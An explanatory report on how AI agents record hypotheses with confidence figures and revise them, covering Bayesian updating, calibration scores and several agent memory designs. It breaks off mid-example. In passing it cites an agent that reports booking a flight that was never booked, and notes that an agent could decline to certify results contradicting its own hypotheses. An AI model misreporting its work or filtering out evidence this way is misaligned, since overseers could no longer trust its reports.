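# How AI agents form theories, assign confidence to them and revise them: calibration and self-confirming beliefs

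## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold a theory with a number attached?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Agents rarely see their whole situation, so they have to form hypotheses about it. Some write down each hypothesis with a probability, which they update as observations come in. Researchers study how well these probabilities match the facts and how closely the updates follow the evidence, using methods mostly taken from weather forecasting and probability theory.

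*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent that sends requests to an outside service, "API X", and gets timeouts, meaning that no reply arrives within the time limit. The service may be down for good, or it may be limiting how many requests it accepts in a short period, in which case waiting and trying again would work. The agent sees only the timeouts, which both explanations predict. According to the paper, most existing memory systems would store only the conclusion "API X failed", and the agent would avoid the service from then on. An agent that attaches numbers might instead store "API X is down: 0.60", which leaves 0.40 for every other explanation and so gives the agent a reason to try again at some point.

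Often an agent can find out whether a tool is reliable only by trying it again. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, count unreliable tools as a separate source of uncertainty for agents, because a model cannot estimate this uncertainty by introspection. Repeating the query sometimes reduces it.

### Where a hypothesis can live

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The model only turns text into more text. A program around it, the scaffold, supplies the prompts, runs the tool calls, returns the results and enforces any rules. Some engineers call this program a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, but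 "scaffold" here covers both. Testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. So when an agent fails to revise a hypothesis, the model may have misjudged the new observation, or the scaffold may never have passed the observation to the model.

The model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Instructions, earlier reasoning and tool results all take up space in it, and models recall details less accurately as it fills. On long tasks, the scaffold therefore has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. External memory is whatever the agent stores outside the window and reads back later.

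An agent can keep a hypothesis in any of these places, and the choice affects what can happen to it. A hypothesis in passing reasoning ("probably a rate limit, wait a minute") lasts until the next compaction and may be lost then. In a notes file it can last for weeks, but as free text that may or may not include a number or the reasons for it. Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest ways to save space. This is sensible, but it means that "API X failed" can stay in the notes long after the error messages behind it have been cleared.

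The most orderly way to store a theory and its number is in a structured record with fixed fields. The registry in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), for example, holds each hypothesis's statement, its probability and a log of every change. A person can use such a record to look up the agent's confidence at any step and which observation changed it. Most of the measurements that matter for this subject need at least that information.

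### Revising the number

The standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 0.60 is odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the odds form of the rule, which for a hypothesis H and an observation E amounts to:

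$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.60 to "API X is down" and then checks the provider's status page, which reports no outage. Status pages are slow to update, so suppose the page reports no outage 30% of the time during a real outage and 90% of the time when there is none. The observation is then three times as likely if the hypothesis is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3, and the odds of an outage fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, so the agent should now think an outage is less likely than not.

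The same observation would have lowered a more confident agent's confidence by less. An agent that starts at 0.95 has odds of 19. A third of that is about 6.3, which gives a new confidence of 0.86. An agent that still thinks the service is down after seeing a normal status page may therefore have done nothing wrong. The rule sets the factor by which the odds change, which is the same for both agents.

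This is harder in practice for two reasons. First, the agent has to estimate the 30% and the 90% itself. For the second figure, it needs some idea of what else could be wrong, since "not down" covers rate limits, a bad network connection, an expired password and causes it hasn't thought of. Second, it has to recognize whether evidence is new. If it reloads the same status page a minute later and divides the odds by three again, it counts one fact twice.

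### Scoring the numbers

If an agent assigns a probability of 0.60 to an outage and the outage happens, that one result doesn't show whether 0.60 was a good estimate. Judging it requires a set of predictions with known outcomes. The agent's own report isn't enough to establish those outcomes, because it can be wrong. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports that it booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

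We can check such a collection for two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches frequency. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the usual example, that it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well the figures separate true statements from false ones, whatever the figures' absolute level.

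The table below uses invented data for three agents judging the same ten timeouts. Each agent gives its confidence that the service is down, and the service is down for six of the ten.

| Occasion | Down? | Varied figures | Always the base rate | Inflated figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
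| 5 | no | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 6 | yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 7 | yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 8 | no | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 9 | no | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10 | no | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of calibration, we group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between that confidence and the share that came true, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The agent with varied figures said 0.80 five times and was right four times, and said 0.40 five times and was right twice, so both gaps are zero. The inflated agent's gaps are 0.10 and 0.30, which average to 0.20.

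The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect item, in which the correct item has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 24 such pairs. With the varied figures, the true case has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

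The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A stated probability of 0.80 adds 0.04 to the total before averaging if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lin and colleagues describe Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the score into three parts. The first depends only on the base rate, the overall share of statements that are true, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three agents. Miscalibration raises the score from there, and discrimination lowers it. Discrimination lowers the score by 0.04 for both the varied and the inflated figures, but miscalibration adds 0.05 for the inflated ones.

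The agent in the middle column always states the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its figures carry no information about which timeouts are real outages. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with the same constant 0.6. This agent even gets a better Brier score than the inflated one, whose figures do carry some information. But the inflated agent is easy to correct by reading its 0.90 as 0.80 and its 0.70 as 0.40, while no relabelling can make identical figures distinguish outages from other timeouts.

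Both properties matter once the agent has to act. Suppose a retry is worth making whenever the chance of an outage is below one half. The agent with varied figures retries on five occasions and gets through on three. The constant agent and the inflated one never retry, so each misses all four occasions when the service was up.

Real confidence signals show the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence figures taken from a model's statements, its behaviour and its internal activity. Their expected calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart statistically, but the behavioural signal had more than double the resolution (the discrimination part of the Brier score) of the stated one. The pooled figures come from different questions for each signal, which weakens the comparison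 somewhat.

ECE has another weakness in small samples. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a forecaster can get a lower error by always stating the base rate than by honestly reporting the true probabilities. An honest forecaster who uses many different probabilities has only a few outcomes for each, so chance alone produces gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. In the ten-row table, changing one outcome would move a gap by 0.20.

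Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers as well.

### What "belief" means, and three ways it goes wrong

"Belief" here means what an agent states and acts on. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a similarly loose way, for what a model expresses in its output. Neither that paper nor this report tries to settle whether language models believe things as people do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a practical alternative from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to credit a system with a belief to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

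Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested that idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments) and asked each model 16 differently framed questions about every case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single hidden number per case from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the unseen answers correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time with highly capable models, and much less often with weaker ones. Stated probabilities were also fairly good measurements of the hidden number. This is decent evidence that when an agent states a confidence of 0.60, the number is linked to its other answers and decisions, at least for yes-or-no questions and strong models. But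 the hidden number shifts as a model reasons, and on the Dennett-style account a change of context can easily alter what a model appears to believe.

Three failures are easy to run together:

- Overconfidence means that an agent's figures are too high: of the statements it gives 90%, perhaps 70% are true.
- Belief entrenchment is a statistical tendency for updates to go in the direction of the starting opinion, which breaks the martingale property (the requirement that the expected value of one's later confidence equals one's present confidence).
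- A self-confirming belief lasts because holding it prevents or distorts the evidence that would refute it.

An overconfident agent may still multiply its odds by the right likelihood ratio every time. He and colleagues note that entrenchment is hard to establish from any one update, because the evidence sometimes justifies moving further towards one's initial view. An agent with a reasonable probability and correct arithmetic can also hold a self-confirming belief. For example, if an agent stops calling a service because it assigns 0.60 to "API X is down", it sees no more timeouts or successes. Without new evidence, its probability stays at 0.60 long after the service has come back.

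## How do agents write down their hypotheses and revise the confidence in them?

An agent that records 0.60 confidence in the hypothesis "API X is down" needs a way to revise that number, and designers have built two. In an elicited update, the scaffold gives the model a new observation and prompts it for a new number. In a computed update, the model supplies only the inputs, such as how strongly the observation supports the hypothesis, and a fixed formula calculates the new number. Both methods rely on the model's judgement, so using a formula doesn't make the result objective, though it does limit how that judgement can affect the number.

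### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced a detailed elicited design, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), in July 2026. It gives a research agent seven extra tools and a registry for its hypotheses. A hypothesis goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes it in plain language, along with an observation that would test it, a prior (starting) probability and a written rationale for that prior.
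2. The agent runs a test with its ordinary tools and attaches the result as evidence. It labels the evidence by kind, such as simulation or literature, and by direction: supports, refutes or inconclusive.
3. If the evidence comes from a computation or an analysis, the agent has to certify that both the set-up and the result are sound. Without that certificate the registry stores the evidence, marks it insufficient and leaves the probability where it was.
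4. Once the evidence is through this gate, the agent states a new probability and gives its reasons.
5. The agent can declare the hypothesis supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2. It can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test any further as "dormant", again with a reason.

The registry enforces the gate and the thresholds. It also logs each step as a new event and never replaces or deletes earlier ones. The agent can only refine or merge hypotheses that have a verdict or at least one piece of evidence.

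One hypothesis in the paper started at a probability of 0.35. The agent attached a piece of evidence, lowered the probability to 0.16 and declared the hypothesis refuted, which the registry allowed because 0.16 is below 0.2. The protocol doesn't require a likelihood ratio, but the two probabilities imply one. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. If the hypothesis had started at 0.60, the same evidence would have lowered the probability only to 0.35, and the hypothesis would have stayed open.

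The gate is weak because the agent that proposed the hypothesis also decides whether a result counts. If the agent declines to certify a result that contradicts the hypothesis, the probability doesn't change. The log would show this, but someone would have to read it.

The test tasks came from materials science and used machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are programs that estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. For each compound in a family, the agent had to find the crystal structure to which one such program assigned the lowest energy, and explain the pattern. The base model, GPT-5.5, had some knowledge of the chemistry but couldn't determine the program's results without running it.

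The agent revised its confidence both up and down. For one family of compounds, it started with 0.45 confidence that differences in size and bonding could order the atoms without any difference in charge, and two tests raised this to 0.83. Its confidence in a textbook electronic mechanism fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in a refinement of that mechanism fell from 0.58 to 0.18. It resolved every hypothesis in all three tasks and ended each task with a general rule at 0.90 confidence or higher.

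The paper also compared HEP with a planning agent, which makes a plan, carries it out and replans. Both agents had the same model, research goal and computing tools, and each did three runs. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a belief. The HEP agent went straight from evidence to a belief update 78% of the time. Part of this difference comes from how steps were counted. A HEP tool call that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update, while the planning agent had no such tool and would have had to state an update without being asked. So planning agents don't seem to write down revised beliefs unprompted, but they may still revise them.

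Weaker models made less use of the same tools. On one task, GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. The chains of refined and merged hypotheses also got shorter, from 4.7 generations for GPT-5.5 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.7 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. These averages are rough because each model had only three runs, but they all show the same trend.

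The most worrying result is that every hypothesis to which the agent gave a prior above 0.7 ended up supported. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* suggests that either the agent gave high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough. The thresholds also make it easier to support such a hypothesis than to reject it. Moving from 0.70 up to 0.8 takes evidence only 1.7 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, while moving from 0.70 down to 0.2 takes evidence about nine times as probable if it is false as if it is true.

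Merged hypotheses had an average prior of 0.81, against 0.35 for ideas proposed from scratch, so the typical merged hypothesis is above the threshold for "supported" as soon as the agent writes it down. This can be reasonable, since the hypotheses it combines have already been tested. But if it asserts everything they assert, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. There is some evidence that the high priors were reasonable for the final rules, because the agent checked each rule by predicting the preferred structures of compounds it hadn't examined when it formed the rule. It's unclear whether the other high priors were reasonable.

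### Certainty in words

An elicited update can produce a verbal label instead of a number. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two small language models. One maintains a list of short claims about the environment, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The other chooses actions based on the goal, the latest observation and the list. It doesn't receive the history, so it can't use earlier information that the first model left off the list.

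The prompt ties most of the labels to a type of evidence. "Confirmed" means that the agent observed the fact this turn, and "almost certain" means that it observed the fact earlier and nothing has contradicted it since. "Possible" might describe a room that the agent hasn't visited but has some reason to expect. A label therefore shows a little of why the agent is confident, which a number such as 0.95 doesn't. The model upgrades a claim to "confirmed" when an observation confirms it, and replaces the claim at once when an observation contradicts it. These rules suit a text game, where the room descriptions are reliable. They would suit an agent with unreliable tools much less, because a single misleading error message would overturn a well-supported claim.

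Singh and colleagues trained both models by reinforcement learning on text-adventure quests and tested them on three kinds of game. With the larger of two base models, the pair succeeded in 79.3% of games, compared with 74.0% for a model trained to act directly. Reducing the seven certainty labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the pair's success rate to 65.3%. With the smaller base model, the same change lowered it from 72.8% to 68.3%. Gradations of certainty seem to help the agent choose actions, but how much they help varies a lot between models.

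The labels did worse as measurements of probability. Singh and colleagues gave each label a nominal probability, had another language model judge which claims were true, and calculated a Brier score, where lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. They describe this as below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, but both scores are above 0.25, so an agent that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would have scored better.

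Much of the measured error probably comes from the label "unknown". The scoring treated it as a probability of about 0, although the prompt defined it as having no evidence. Early in a game, 68% of the claims labeled "unknown" were true, and each of those true claims counted as a confident mistake. The highest labels were reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and at least 91% of "almost certain" claims being true. The errors were mostly underconfidence, which Singh and colleagues consider safer than overconfidence because a hesitant agent keeps exploring.

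### Three formulas

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe a memory system, Hindsight, that stores facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries and opinions in four separate networks. An opinion is a sentence with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 and the time at which the agent formed it. When a new fact arrives, the system finds opinions that mention the same people or things, or that are similar in meaning. A language model then decides whether the fact reinforces, weakens or contradicts each opinion, or is neutral. The formula does the rest, with a fixed step size α:

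$$c' = \begin{cases} \min(c+\alpha,\ 1) & \text{reinforce} \\ \max(c-\alpha,\ 0) & \text{weaken} \\ \max(c-2\alpha,\ 0) & \text{contradict} \\ c & \text{neutral} \end{cases}$$

In the paper's example, an agent believes with 0.70 confidence that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science. News of Python's dominance in AI raises its confidence to 0.85. Later facts about rival languages lower it to 0.55, and the agent also softens the wording of the belief. These numbers fit one "reinforce" update and one "contradict" update with a step of 0.15.

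The rule is easy to follow, but equal steps in probability don't represent equal amounts of evidence. Going from 0.50 to 0.65 multiplies the odds by about 1.9, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 multiplies them by 4.75. One more reinforcing fact takes the agent from 0.95 to certainty. The classifier can also give only four answers, so a rumour and a controlled experiment can move an opinion by the same amount.

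Hindsight did very well on two tests of conversational memory. On one of them, LongMemEval, it raised the accuracy of a small open model from 39.0% to 83.6%. But the questions in these tests are mostly about what someone said and when. Latimer and colleagues kept the influence of the agent's configurable personality low for that reason, and the scores don't show whether the confidence figures in the opinion network end up well calibrated.

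The system from Liao and colleagues, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions about the same thing side by side. They designed it against what they call self-reinforcing error, in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and never revisits the alternatives. When an observation supports a candidate, a language model estimates the strength of that support, Δ, between 0 and 1. A rule called noisy-OR then raises the candidate's probability *p*:

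$$p' = \min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

The quantity 1 − *p* is the remaining doubt, and the observation removes a fraction Δ of it. With a strength of 0.5, each supporting observation halves the doubt. The formula cannot lower a probability, so BeliefMem handles contrary evidence separately. If an observation supports a different conclusion about the same thing, the system drops the old candidate's probability to 0.25, whatever it was before, and archives the earlier value. By the rule as written, further contrary observations leave it at 0.25.

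Noisy-OR also doesn't account for how well a rival hypothesis explains the observation. A new BeliefMem entry starts with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose "API X is down" starts at 0.70 and three more timeouts arrive, each with a strength of 0.5. Its confidence rises to 0.85, 0.93 and 0.96. But if a rate limit is the only other explanation and would produce the timeouts just as reliably, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' theorem would leave the confidence at 0.70. Liao and colleagues describe the stored values as confidence scores for ranking and updating, "not calibrated probabilities", and the values for competing answers to one question needn't add up to 1.

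On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, an agent using BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, against 54.0% with the best rival memory system and 22.4% with no memory. The 59.9% result used half of the available memory data; with all of it, the agent completed 58.7%. On LoCoMo, which asks questions about long conversations, BeliefMem scored 42.4 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with the closest rival's reported score of 41.0.

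Two variants help to show which part of the design matters:

| Memory | ALFWorld tasks completed | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with probabilities | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| Candidates, probabilities hidden from the agent | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most likely conclusion | 28.7% | 22.6 |

Just keeping the alternatives accounts for about three quarters of the gain over storing one conclusion on the household tasks, but less than a third on the conversations. Most of the gain there comes from the probabilities, perhaps because the agent more often has to choose between conflicting statements.

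None of this tests the API story directly. For ALFWorld, Liao and colleagues built the memory once, from expert demonstrations, before the agent began, so the agent never had to reconsider something because of its own failed action. In a separate experiment that comes closer, they took 102 badly wrong memories and ran ten updates on each, drawing on five accurate and five misleading observations. The correct conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often as in a memory with a single stored conclusion, and it needed 4.75 updates on average. But the experimenters supplied these observations, whereas an agent that has written off a tool has to gather them itself.

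The formula closest to Bayes' theorem is the one that Wu and Lu (2026), in *CauProphet*, use for an agent that collects claims about cause and effect. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds, so the update becomes a sum:

$$L = h + \sum_{\text{supporting}} w_i - \sum_{\text{contradicting}} w_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

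Here *h* is the starting log-odds and *w* is the weight of a claim. The model rates its confidence in each claim as low, medium or high, and the system converts the rating to a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2, which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.6, 2.7 and 7.4. The starting value also has three levels, equivalent to probabilities of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.78.

CauProphet guards against counting evidence twice by letting each episode contribute only one claim about a given relationship. If the agent changes its verdict on an episode, the new claim replaces the old one. If it proposes the same hypothesis repeatedly, only the strongest proposal counts. The system also keeps claims about different conditions or time scales apart, so a pattern that held for a week doesn't count as evidence about a year. These precautions matter because the sum is valid only if the claims are independent of one another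 once we know whether the relationship holds. The weights are guesses, and a "high" from an overconfident model still counts for 7.4.

Wu and Lu report that CauProphet's rankings of next-day stock returns had a 25.4% higher average correlation with the actual rankings than those of an agent with plain text notes. The entire gain comes from one of the twelve half-year periods tested, the second half of 2016, when the agent with text notes chose a formula that ranked stocks the wrong way round. In the other eleven periods, that agent was very slightly ahead on average. CauProphet also correctly answered 28.6% of 24 questions about unfolding news events, against 21.3% for a baseline agent. Both comparisons test the whole system, which includes causal analysis tools and written explanations without any score, so they provide little evidence about the log-odds rule itself.

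### Revision without degrees

A much older theory of changing one's mind uses no numbers. In 1985 the philosophers Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed a set of postulates, now known as AGM after their initials, for how a rational agent should change a set of beliefs that it simply accepts. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, applies a version of them to Kumiho, a memory system for AI agents. The main requirements are:

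- Success: after revising its beliefs to include a new statement, the agent believes that statement.
- Consistency: if the new statement doesn't contradict itself, the resulting beliefs don't contradict one another.
- Vacuity: if the new statement conflicts with nothing, the agent gives nothing up.
- Relevance and Core-Retainment: when the agent drops a belief, it drops others only if they are connected to it. These two come from later work by Hansson.

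In Kumiho, a belief such as "the client prefers warm tones" is an item with a chain of versions. If the client now prefers cool tones, the agent writes a new version, links it to the old one as its replacement and moves a "current" tag to it. The old version stays in the database, where a person can look it up, but the agent's ordinary searches no longer return it. Kumiho also records which conclusions depend on which assumptions, so when an assumption fails, it can list every later conclusion that relied on it. None of the three formulas above does this.

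Park's software passed all 49 automated scenarios testing whether it obeys the postulates. A system can satisfy every postulate and still be wrong about the world, because the Success postulate requires it to accept whatever the agent writes. Consistency also depends partly on the agent, which has to identify the stored items that conflict with a complicated new statement.

All-or-nothing revision works well for facts that have a definite current value and a trustworthy source, such as a client's stated preference. With the timeouts, it makes the agent choose between "down" and "not down" when the evidence establishes neither. Park accepts that Hindsight's confidence scores work well in practice, and presents the postulates as a way to add guarantees to such systems.

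### The same evidence under each rule

To see how far the rules differ, suppose an agent starts with a confidence of 0.60 in "API X is down", then makes two observations that support it and one that goes against it. The inputs are illustrative, and neither BeliefMem nor CauProphet would actually start a new entry at 0.60. For Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratios are 2, 2 and 1/4. For CauProphet, the two supporting claims have medium weight and the contrary one has high weight. Hindsight's step is 0.15, and the contrary fact counts as "contradict". BeliefMem's evidence strength is 0.5. The table gives the agent's confidence after each observation.

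| Rule | Support, support, contrary | Contrary, support, support |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 0.75, 0.86, **0.60** | 0.27, 0.43, **0.60** |
| CauProphet's weights | 0.80, 0.92, **0.60** | 0.17, 0.36, **0.60** |
| Hindsight's steps | 0.75, 0.90, **0.60** | 0.30, 0.45, **0.60** |
| BeliefMem's noisy-OR and reset | 0.80, 0.90, **0.25** | 0.25, 0.63, **0.81** |
| Replacement, as in Kumiho | down, down, **up** | up, down, **down** |

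Under Bayes' theorem, the confidence returns to 0.60 in either order, because 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1. CauProphet's weights cancel in the same way. Hindsight's steps also cancel, but only because the confidence stays below its maximum of 1.0. If it started at 0.80, two reinforcing facts would raise it to 1.0, with the second increase cut short by the cap, and the contradiction would then lower it to 0.70. If the contradiction came first, the confidence would end at 0.80.

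BeliefMem puts the probability of an outage at 0.25 or about 0.81, depending only on the order in which the same evidence arrives. An agent that retries the service whenever this probability is below one half would retry in the first case but not in the second.

Both the reset and Kumiho have a fair reason to take the order of observations into account, because the world changes. A service that was down this morning may be up now, and then the latest observation should count for more than the earlier ones. But the reset doesn't depend on how much time has passed or how reliable the contrary observation is. It treats a successful call and a doubtful remark in a forum alike, provided the model extracts a conflicting conclusion from each. A Bayesian agent can handle change by letting old evidence fade, but it then has to estimate how quickly services fail and recover.

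HEP and Agent-BRACE have no row in the table because they ask the model for its updated confidence, and no rule determines the figure it gives. The model can adjust its figure if two observations turn out to be the same fact or a test was badly designed, whereas a formula can do this only if its designer planned for it. But the model may also treat the same evidence differently at different times. With a log of every figure, we can at least calculate the likelihood ratios that the agent's updates imply and check whether they make sense.

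### Why did the number change?

After the first three rows of the table, the agent has three new pieces of evidence, but its recorded confidence is 0.60, the same as at the start. The agent should act differently in these two situations, though. An untested 0.60 is a good reason to run a quick test, while a 0.60 based on strong evidence both for and against the hypothesis suggests a more complicated cause, such as an intermittent outage.

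Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Hindsight in *Closing the Feedback Loop*. They point out that if confidence in an opinion falls from 0.85 to 0.55, the system doesn't record which facts caused the fall or under what conditions. An agent needs that record when earlier conditions return. For example, if its trading rule failed in a volatile market, it should be able to tell once the market calms down that volatility was the reason for its low confidence.

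Cui and colleagues give each rule an append-only log. After each batch of predictions, one model compares the agent's reasoning with and without its stored rules and judges which rules helped. Another model adds the verdicts to the logs. A third can switch off a rule that keeps failing, but the rule and its log remain, so the system can avoid proposing the same rule again and reconsider it if circumstances change. They argue that rewriting a rule in place, as several earlier systems do, quietly invalidates all the evidence collected about the old wording.

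So the objection applies to a number stored alone, and several of these designs store more. HEP links every change to a piece of evidence and a written reason. BeliefMem archives earlier confidence figures. In CauProphet the probability is a sum over stored claims, so anyone can remove a doubtful claim and recalculate.

A log may need more space than the model has, and its history doesn't help an agent that reads only the current confidence figure. The reasons in the log are the agent's own account, and may not be why the figure actually changed. The agent may also fail to fill in the log. In one of the HEP runs with GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran its computations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

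## When is it right to discount evidence against a belief?

An agent that barely changes its confidence after a contrary result may be ignoring evidence, or it may have a good reason to distrust the result. To tell which, we need a standard for how much a result should count. Philosophers and statisticians worked out most of that standard for human reasoners.

### The expected change is zero

Suppose someone has 0.60 confidence in a hypothesis and is about to run a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The overall chance of a positive result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which equals the starting confidence only by coincidence. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result raises the person's confidence to 0.48/0.60 = 0.80, and a negative one lowers it to 0.12/0.40 = 0.30. The average of these two values, weighted by the chance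 of each result, is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as the starting confidence.

The same thing happens with any hypothesis H and any test. If H is true, the test gives either a positive result E or a negative one, so:

$$P(H) = P(H, E) + P(H, \neg E) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

The last expression is the average of the two possible later confidences, weighted by their probabilities, and it equals the present confidence, as the martingale property requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, calls this property "conservation of expected evidence". The Martingale Score (He et al.) measures how far language models depart from it.

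The property allows large changes of mind, as long as the person can't predict their direction on average. It also allows rises to be much more common than falls. Someone who starts at 0.95 and runs the same test has a 78% chance of a positive result. That result would raise their confidence to 0.98, while a negative one would lower it to 0.84. A long run of small increases is therefore no sign of bias in a confident person, provided that the occasional negative result lowers their confidence by more than three times as much as a positive one raises it. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes a pattern that can't be right, "inevitable belief reinforcement", in which a gambler grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green.

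The philosopher Bas van Fraassen arrived at a closely related principle, Reflection, by asking how people should treat their own future opinions. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, states it roughly as follows: your current credence (degree of belief) should equal your expected future credence. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, gives a conditional version. Supposing that your confidence in a claim will be 0.80 tomorrow, your confidence in it today should be 0.80.

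Reflection has well-known counterexamples. Van Fraassen (1995) writes that most of them resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Ulysses shouldn't adopt in advance the opinions he expects to have then. The martingale property avoids this problem because it concerns only opinions formed by applying Bayes' theorem to new evidence.

### Counting all the evidence, and counting it once

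Philosophers use the requirement of total evidence to decide which results a person has to take into account. The martingale property doesn't determine this. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* defines the requirement as conditioning one's degrees of belief on all one's evidence. Schurz elsewhere names Rudolf Carnap, writing in 1950, as one of the people who introduced it.

Deductive logic doesn't require us to consider all the available evidence, as Patrick Suppes points out in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*. A valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn, but a probability that is right given half the evidence can be badly wrong given all of it.

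Schurz's justification of the requirement builds on a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that someone who can use evidence for free should never expect to make worse decisions by using it. Suppose the person with 0.60 confidence has to guess whether the hypothesis is true. Without the test, they should guess "true", with a 60% chance of being right. With the test, they should guess "true" after a positive result and "false" after a negative one, which raises their chance of being right to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 76%.

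Using evidence usually takes effort, though. Suppes objects that many statistical procedures leave out some of the available data because using all of it would be too unwieldy. This seems fairly harmless when the choice of what to leave out doesn't depend on which side the data favour.

The opposite mistake is to count some evidence more than once. Yudkowsky's *One Argument Against An Army* describes a country, Freedonia, that suspects its neighbour Sylvania of causing meteor strikes on its cities. Three facts point to Sylvania: the strikes were near the Sylvanian border, Sylvania's stock markets behaved oddly beforehand, and its ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". When someone objects that Sylvania trades heavily with Freedonia, a believer recites the three facts, finds they outweigh the objection three to one, and keeps the belief. When someone else objects that Sylvania has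 no space programme, the believer recites the same three facts again.

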